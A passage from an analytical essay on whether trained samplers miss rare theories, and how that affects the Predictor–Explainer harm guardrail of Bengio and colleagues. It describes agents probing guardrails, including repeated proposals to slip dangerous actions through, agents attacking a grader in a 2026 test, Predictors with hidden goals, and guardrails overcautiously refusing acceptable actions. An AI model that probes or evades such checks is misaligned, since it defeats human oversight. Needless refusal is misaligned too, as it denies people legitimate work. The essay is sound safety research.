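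The test needs only samples, not probabilities, so it works in large spaces. In a simplified astronomy problem with 256 unknown pixel values, 500 simulations were enough to distinguish a slightly biased sampler from an exact one.

Lemos and colleagues prove that if a sampler passes the test for every possible way of choosing the reference points, its posterior is correct. Their theorem assumes that the parameters are continuous and that the sampler gives some probability to everything the posterior does. A sampler that has dropped a theory altogether violates the second assumption, which is the one a guardrail's designers would most like to test. The reference points also have to depend on the data. In one experiment, a sampler that ignored the data passed when the points were independent of the data and failed when they depended on it.

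Small coverage gaps remain hard to detect. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) reduces the TARP result to one score, the average gap between expected and measured coverage. If the benign and cautious theories are equally likely to lie nearer the reference point, a sampler that misses the cautious one produces an average gap of about 0.005. With 500 simulations, an exact sampler would score about 0.014 from random variation alone. Even reducing that noise to 0.005 would take around 4,000 simulations.

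Neither test can show that the theories themselves describe the world poorly. The simulated data come from the same prior and likelihood that the sampler uses, so the test cannot detect when real data come from a different distribution.

### Consistency within small batches

Da Silva and colleagues propose a measure for GFlowNets called flow consistency in subgraphs. It compares probabilities only within small batches of theories, so the normalizing constant cancels. For each batch, a program estimates the probability that the sampler produces each theory, then scales these probabilities to add up to 1 and scales the rewards the same way. The measure is the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions, averaged over many batches.

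For the sampler that has almost lost theory C, the possible pairs give these results:

| Batch | Shares by reward | Sampler's shares | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.67, 0.33 | nearly 1, nearly 0 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 0.60, 0.40 | nearly 1, nearly 0 | 0.40 |

If each pair is equally likely to be selected, the score is 0.24 and the failure is obvious. Da Silva and colleagues prove that, if every batch of the chosen size could be selected, the score is zero only when the sampler is exact.

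Their implementation draws routes with a fixed policy and builds its batches from the end points. In their summary of the work, Henrique and Mesquita use an exploratory policy, which they normally define as the sampler with some random moves. Theory C would then hardly ever enter a batch, nearly all batches would contain A and B, and the score would be close to zero.

The measure's rank correlation with the full total variation distance was 0.99 when the sampler chose sets of 16 items out of 32, and 0.90 for short sequences. The measure also took up to a thousand times less computation. But in both tasks, the log reward is a sum of separate contributions from the items, which makes isolated modes unlikely. The high correlations therefore don't show that the measure would detect an isolated mode.

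The paper also gives an upper limit on the true distance, but this limit isn't much use for approving a sampler. With 32 batches, the number used in some of the experiments, the allowance for random variation alone is 0.43 at 95% confidence. The limit also includes the largest error on any possible batch, which nobody knows.

Still, the batch measure is better than some common alternatives. One popular accuracy score divides the average reward of the samples by the average under the target and caps the result at 100%. Da Silva and colleagues applied it to two altered GFlowNets that provably learn the wrong distribution. Both scored 100% on sets and on collections with repeated items, while an ordinary GFlowNet scored 94% on sets and 81% on the collections. The altered versions also found more high-reward objects, but the batch measure ranked the ordinary GFlowNet as the most accurate. In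 the patch example, a sampler that dropped theory C would have a higher average reward and so score 100% on the popular measure.

Engineers can remove much of the blind spot by supplementing the batches with hand-written theories, theories that MCMC visited and theories that other training runs found. The measure then amounts to running the hand-written-theory check on hundreds of theories at once.

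### The checks and the causes of a miss

A sampler may miss a theory because training never reached it, because the sampler generated it early in training but later stopped, or because the network cannot represent it alongside the others.

| Check | Never visited | Found, then lost | Beyond the network's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory written by hand | Yes, for that theory | Yes, for that theory | Yes, for that theory |
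| Planted theories | If some are as hard to reach as the real ones | If training is as long and varied as in the real case | If some are as hard to represent as the real ones |
| Two runs compared | Only if one run reaches it by luck | Often, if the runs lose different theories | Only if the runs use different networks |
| Good–Turing estimate | No | No | No |
| Long Monte Carlo run | If the run reaches it | If the run reaches it | If the run reaches it |
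| Simulation-based calibration and TARP | If such theories are often the true one in simulations | If such theories are often the true one in simulations | If such theories are often the true one in simulations |
| Consistency within batches | Only if theories from another source enter the batches | If the batches include theories saved during training | If the affected theories enter the batches |

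## Whether the evidence carries over to harm estimates

Most of the modes that samplers missed in the experiments were grid cells, molecules or sequences. Anyone building a guardrail has to judge how far these failures predict that a sampler will miss theories about harm.

### Why a guardrail might miss less than the benchmarks suggest

In Kim and colleagues' deceptive grid, the cells around the best blocks have only one ten-thousandth the reward of the plus sign that attracts the sampler early on. Plausible theories may be easier to reach than those blocks. An engineer who first suspects a memory leak might come to suspect a database conflict instead by revising one part of the explanation at a time, with each version explaining some of the crash logs.

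But this gets less likely as data accumulate. Suppose a half-revised theory gives each observation 1% less probability than the theories on either side of it. After about 920 observations, its likelihood is a ten-thousandth of theirs, which matches the gap on the grid. After 10,000 observations, it is about $10^{-44}$ of theirs. With enough data, a real posterior could be harder to explore than the grid, which researchers built to be difficult.

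The benchmark networks were also small and started with no knowledge of the problem. A pretrained language model's training data includes many accident reports, so one of its first hundred guesses might be a conflict between two programs. That would remove the most common obstacle, since a sampler usually learns a mode once routes keep reaching it. But the model's guesses follow what people have written, so it would help least with dangers that nobody has described.

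Most benchmark samplers receive only the total reward for a finished object. When the object is a theory, a program can also identify which observations the theory explains badly and revise the part responsible.

A guardrail may not need every mode either. Suppose 20 theories predict harm from an action, and finding any one of them is enough to block it. On the largest grid in the main comparison, the Teacher's rate was 19%. A sampler that found each theory with that probability would find at least one about 98.5% of the time. At the on-policy rate of 1.3%, it would do so about 23% of the time. Both calculations assume that the misses are independent. They may not be. For example, if all 20 theories involve interactions between programs and the sampler never produces such theories, it will miss all of them.

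### Why it might miss more

About one cell in 800 on that grid is a mode. In his February 2024 post, Bengio expects only a tiny fraction of hypotheses to remain plausible given the data. If the theories are 100-bit programs and a thousand of them are plausible, that fraction is about one in $10^{27}$.

Benchmarks also tend to count the objects with the highest rewards. The modes on the deceptive grid have 20 times the reward of the plus sign, whereas the cautious theory in the two-theory example has about a fiftieth of the benign theory's reward. Replaying high-reward objects was one of the more successful remedies on the grids, but in the two-theory example it would mostly replay the benign theory and its variants.

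An agent may react to a guardrail in a way that the grids don't react to a sampler. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous action in 1,000. An agent that proposes a single dangerous action has a 0.1% chance of getting it through, but one that tries 1,000 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This can happen even if the agent intends no harm. If risky actions tend to be profitable and the guardrail blocks those it classifies as dangerous, an agent looking for profit will be left with the ones it misses.

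Capable agents have already put effort into studying the checks on them. *AI Safety* describes how about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a 2026 cybersecurity test. Their main aim was to learn how an automated grader worked.

The benchmark percentages are weak evidence of how often a guardrail would fail, and they could overstate or understate the failure rate. The cause of the missed modes is more likely to apply to guardrails, because no training process learns about a theory it never tries. How much a missed theory matters depends on how the guardrail estimates harm.

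### The Predictor and the Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, describes a neural network called the Predictor. Given some context and a statement that is either true or false, such as "the patch will corrupt the records", it directly outputs the probability that the statement is true. This approach doesn't rely on drawing complete theories. The Predictor's training data separate facts from claims. If a company has said that its product is safe, the data record that the company said so but leave open whether the product is safe.

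A second network, the Explainer, suggests other statements that might bear on the question, such as "two programs write to the same database". The Predictor estimates how likely each of these is. The system draws truth values from those estimates, gives them to the Predictor as extra context and asks the original question again. After $K$ rounds, the answer is

$$Q(\text{harm} \mid \text{context}) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(\text{harm} \mid \text{context}, z_k),$$

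where $Q$ is the Predictor's probability and $z_k$ is the set of truth values in round $k$.

If the system uses the Predictor alone, there is no list of sampled theories to inspect, so nothing would show that it had missed a theory. In the patch example, the correct probability of harm is 11.5%, but a network that has not learned to allow for a database conflict would output about 0.5%.

The Explainer's omissions can do less damage than a GFlowNet's. A sampler of complete theories that misses theory C gives C's probability to A and B, but when the Explainer fails to suggest a statement, each statement it does suggest is still either true or false, and those two cases cover every possibility. Suppose it suggests only that the hardware is faulty. The Predictor should give this a probability of one third, with a 1% chance of harm if it is true. If it is false, the chance of harm should be 16.7%,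 because the cause could then be either the memory leak or the database conflict. The probability-weighted average is still 11.5%.

But this requires the Predictor to allow for the conflict without being prompted. If it considers only the memory leak when the hardware is sound, it gives 0.1% instead of 16.7%, and the average falls to 0.4%. The Explainer's suggestions matter most when the Predictor's unaided answer is wrong. The GFlowNet evidence is also most relevant here, because Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as an amortized proposal model.

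The Explainer must consider whether each claim in the question is true. If a bug report in the context mentions the database conflict, the conflict will be among the statements. This rule covers dangers that somebody has already pointed out.

Even a statement that the Explainer suggests can drop out of the average. If its probability is 2%, it will come out false in all ten random draws 82% of the time. Engineers could avoid this by asking the Predictor about both the case where the statement is true and the case where it is false, and weighting the answers by 2% and 98%.

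*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) argues that the component that generates ideas doesn't have to be as trustworthy as the one that evaluates them, because a neutral evaluator can reject misleading arguments. That is a good answer to spurious theories, but the evaluator can't assess a theory it never receives.

The argument does give designers more freedom with the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues would not start the Predictor from a pretrained language model, because they want it to learn only from data that separate facts from claims. The Explainer only makes suggestions, so it could perhaps start from such a model.

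### What the accuracy proofs assume

Under Proposition 4.14 of the 2026 paper, the share of deployment questions on which the Predictor makes a confident error shrinks toward zero as training continues. For a small number $\rho$, the Predictor makes a confident error if it gives a probability below $\rho/2$ when the posterior gives more than $\rho$, or if it makes the equivalent mistake near 1. If $\rho$ is 0.01, answering 0.001 when the correct average is 0.019, as in the two-theory example, is a confident error.

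The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all of those questions. A confident error differs from the posterior by more than $\rho/2$, so once nearly all the answers are within $\rho/2$ of the posterior, few can be confident errors. This reasoning is correct, but the coverage experiments cast doubt on the assumption, because they show trained samplers that had not converged to their targets, with little sign of the failure.

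The proposition also limits only the share of questions that the Predictor gets wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. An agent looking for actions that the guardrail will pass would raise those questions more often than they would arise by chance. It would also change its proposals as the Predictor improved, which would change the distribution of questions that the proof assumes is fixed.

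According to Proposition 4.16, with enough data and computation, the Predictor can classify observable statements whose truth follows from the data about as well as the ideal posterior would. The proof requires the posterior to be the only solution with zero loss, and assumes that enough computation will allow the Predictor to reach it. Trajectory balance also has a unique solution at zero loss, but GFlowNets trained with it still missed modes.

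In appendix C.2, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable. They say their accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Before that limit, they would use the Explainer to reduce the error, add a safety margin proportional to the remaining error, and abstain when uncertainty is large.

Setting the margin requires a good estimate of the error, which is hard to get when a theory is unknown. In the two-theory example, a margin wide enough to cover losing the cautious theory would exceed the threshold, so the guardrail would reject every action.

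### Whether a missed theory raises the loss

Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues discuss whether an approximate Predictor might acquire hidden goals, and write that approximation errors "appear as elevated loss or uncertainty". A GFlowNet trained on its own samples can be a counterexample, because its average loss can be close to zero even when it misses half the target distribution.

The best reply is that the Predictor would learn from a fixed dataset rather than from its own samples, and its designers would decide how often each kind of question comes up. The paper requires questions about harm to make up a minimum share of the training. A Predictor that handled a danger poorly would therefore continue to be trained on questions about it, unlike a GFlowNet that has stopped producing routes to a mode.

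Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 patches like the proposed one, and 19 of them caused harm. With the usual logarithmic loss, a Predictor that gives each patch a 0.001 chance of harm has a total loss about 38 higher than one that gives 0.019, so training will push the Predictor strongly towards the right answer. Whitammer and colleagues' results on five-variable graphs also support the reply, since off-policy training removed nearly all the error on those graphs.

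The reply is weaker for a danger that has never occurred. The Predictor can learn about such a danger only through explanations, which during training come from the Explainer, another trained network. A fixed dataset determines the observations but not which explanations the Explainer generates. If those explanations seldom include a database conflict, the Predictor will seldom learn what would follow from one.

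The loss may also rise by too little for anyone to notice. Suppose questions about harm make up 10% of the training questions, and one in 100,000 of them depends on the missed theory. Answering 0.001 instead of 0.019 on those that do raises the average loss by about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. Even this calculation assumes that the program can compare the Predictor with the exact posterior, which is unknown for any realistic problem.

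### What the safety theorem covers

The paper's safety theorem is about dangerous Predictors. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The proof groups Predictors by their loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction at any level. Then

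$$\text{probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor} \;\le\; C \times R.$$

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong approvals that fit together. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. They have not measured either number.

The theorem measures harm by the posterior, not by what would really happen. If the prior and the data make a real danger look negligible, a Predictor that ignores it does not count as dangerous.

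The theorem leaves out honest, uncoordinated mistakes, such as a single wrong approval due to a missed theory. But it does apply to a long series of wrong approvals caused by the same missing theory, because Bengio and colleagues explicitly include patterns from ordinary approximation error. The theorem is reassuring about such theories only if $C \times R$ is small for them too.

$C$ may not be small, even if nothing in the training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, as the argument for a small $C$ holds. Training can neglect improbable theories simply by fitting common cases first. Suppose 1% of training runs produce a Predictor that misses one theory and therefore approves a long series of harmful messages. If $R$ is $10^{-12}$, then $C$ must be at least $10^{10}$. The theorem would still be true, but its bound would be no lower than the 1% failure rate.

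The case for a small $R$ has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors coincide with changes that barely affect the loss. Losing a theory that matters to one training question in a million is one such change.

They propose testing the assumption by training many Predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a small $R$, but the test could not establish that $R$ is small even if it found none. Researchers could add planted theories to this test by giving every Predictor data that leave a known cautious theory with 2% probability, then counting how many Predictors ignore it. LawZero's *Research* page lists no paper that tests a trained Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the work is under way and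 that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales.

### Criticism of the harm bound

The 2024 bounds on harm require the true theory to be on the list of theories with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note submitted to the online forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can check this condition independently. Confirming that the list contains a theory that predicts harm well enough would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its rule against text written with language models, and no replies appear with it.

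The objection overstates the problem with the list itself. The 2026 design allows theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, so the list includes every scientific model that a computer can run. According to the note, the guarantee fails completely if the true theory is absent. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that the posterior would then concentrate on the theories whose predictions of the data are closest to the truth. That helps somewhat, but two theories can predict the same data and give different estimates of harm.

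The objection is more convincing when applied to the theories a trained network can produce, because nobody can confirm that the network covers the true theory without already knowing what it is.

In a forum post sharing the 2024 work of Bengio and colleagues, a co-author expected readers to ask whether obtaining the Bayesian posterior was the hard part, and agreed that it probably was. The post describes the aim as a safety case that includes proofs, which is less ambitious than a formal proof of safety. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio said there are now strong theoretical assurances that the approach could work if training meets certain requirements. The coverage experiments give reason to doubt that training will easily meet them.

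### Margins and targeted search

A safety margin means blocking actions at a lower estimated harm than the designers would accept. In the two-theory example, a sampler that gives the cautious theory a quarter of its proper weight estimates the harm at 0.0055, so halving the threshold from 0.01 to 0.005 blocks the action. But the guardrail then also refuses every action with a correct harm estimate between 0.005 and 0.01, although its designers consider those acceptable.

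If the sampler misses the cautious theory, the estimate is 0.001, the same as for an ordinary harmless action. A threshold low enough to block this action would block the harmless ones too. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a separate estimator of the Predictor's error, so that the margin could be wide only where needed. That estimator would have to learn from known errors, so it might not detect a new kind of miss.

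A search for cautious theories targets the missing theory directly by drawing theories in proportion to their posterior times their predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that a full theory may be too large to search for, and suggest using partial explanations instead, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. If a full theory takes 100 bits to write down and a story takes 30, the number of candidates falls from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^9$. The bounds don't yet cover partial explanations, so this approach would need new ones.

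Targeted search can lead to needless refusals if it is much more thorough than the search for benign theories. Suppose 100 benign theories have a reward of 1 each, but the ordinary sampler has found only one of them. The targeted search then finds ten cautious theories with a reward of 0.02 each and a predicted harm of 0.9. Using only the theories found, the guardrail gives the cautious ones 17% of the probability and estimates the harm at 0.15. If all the benign theories were included, the cautious ones would get 0.2% and the estimate would be about 0.003, so the guardrail would be refusing an acceptable action.

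The credible-set maximum is even more prone to overcaution, because a single theory that predicts high harm can determine the result. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help limit it.

### Tempering and combining samplers

Sampling at a high temperature flattens the target. With only two theories, taking the square root of the posterior weights raises the cautious theory's share from 2% to 12.5%. But if there are also a billion poor theories with a posterior of $10^{-12}$ each, or 0.1% in total, flattening gives them nearly all the draws, and the cautious theory's share falls to 0.014%. Starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually may work better, and Bengio and colleagues mention this as an option. If the program then weights each theory by its actual reward, tempering mostly wastes draws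 and doesn't by itself cause needless refusals.

Engineers can also combine several dissimilar samplers. If each of three samplers misses a given theory 30% of the time and the misses are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if none of the three can find a particular 10% of theories, the combination will miss at least that 10%.

The number of refusals depends on how the engineers combine the three samplers. If each one alone would wrongly refuse 2% of acceptable actions, and these errors are independent, letting any of them veto an action raises the rate to 5.9%. Pooling their theories and recomputing the rewards should avoid most of these extra refusals, because a theory that predicts harm but has little support in the data then gets little weight.

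### When to abstain

Abstaining when the estimate is uncertain works well if the samplers disagree or keep producing new theories. It doesn't help if they have all missed the same theory, because their estimates will then all be low. Engineers could add a trigger that doesn't depend on the samplers, such as an action being unlike anything in the data. This would stop some harmful actions that the samplers missed, but it would also stop many harmless ones. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day and 5% of them are unfamiliar, people would have to review 500. At five minutes each, that is about 42 hours of work a day.

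Refusing can also be risky. If the guardrail refuses the patch, for example, the server keeps crashing. Bengio and colleagues say their 2026 analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and that situations where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

*AI Safety* describes options between approval and refusal, including extra verification, human approval and a safer fallback. It also recommends supplementing the Predictor with controls that are partly independent of it. In the patch example, engineers could first install the patch on a copy of the system with both programs running. The corrupted records could then show up there even if no sampler had generated the hypothesis that two programs were writing to the same database.
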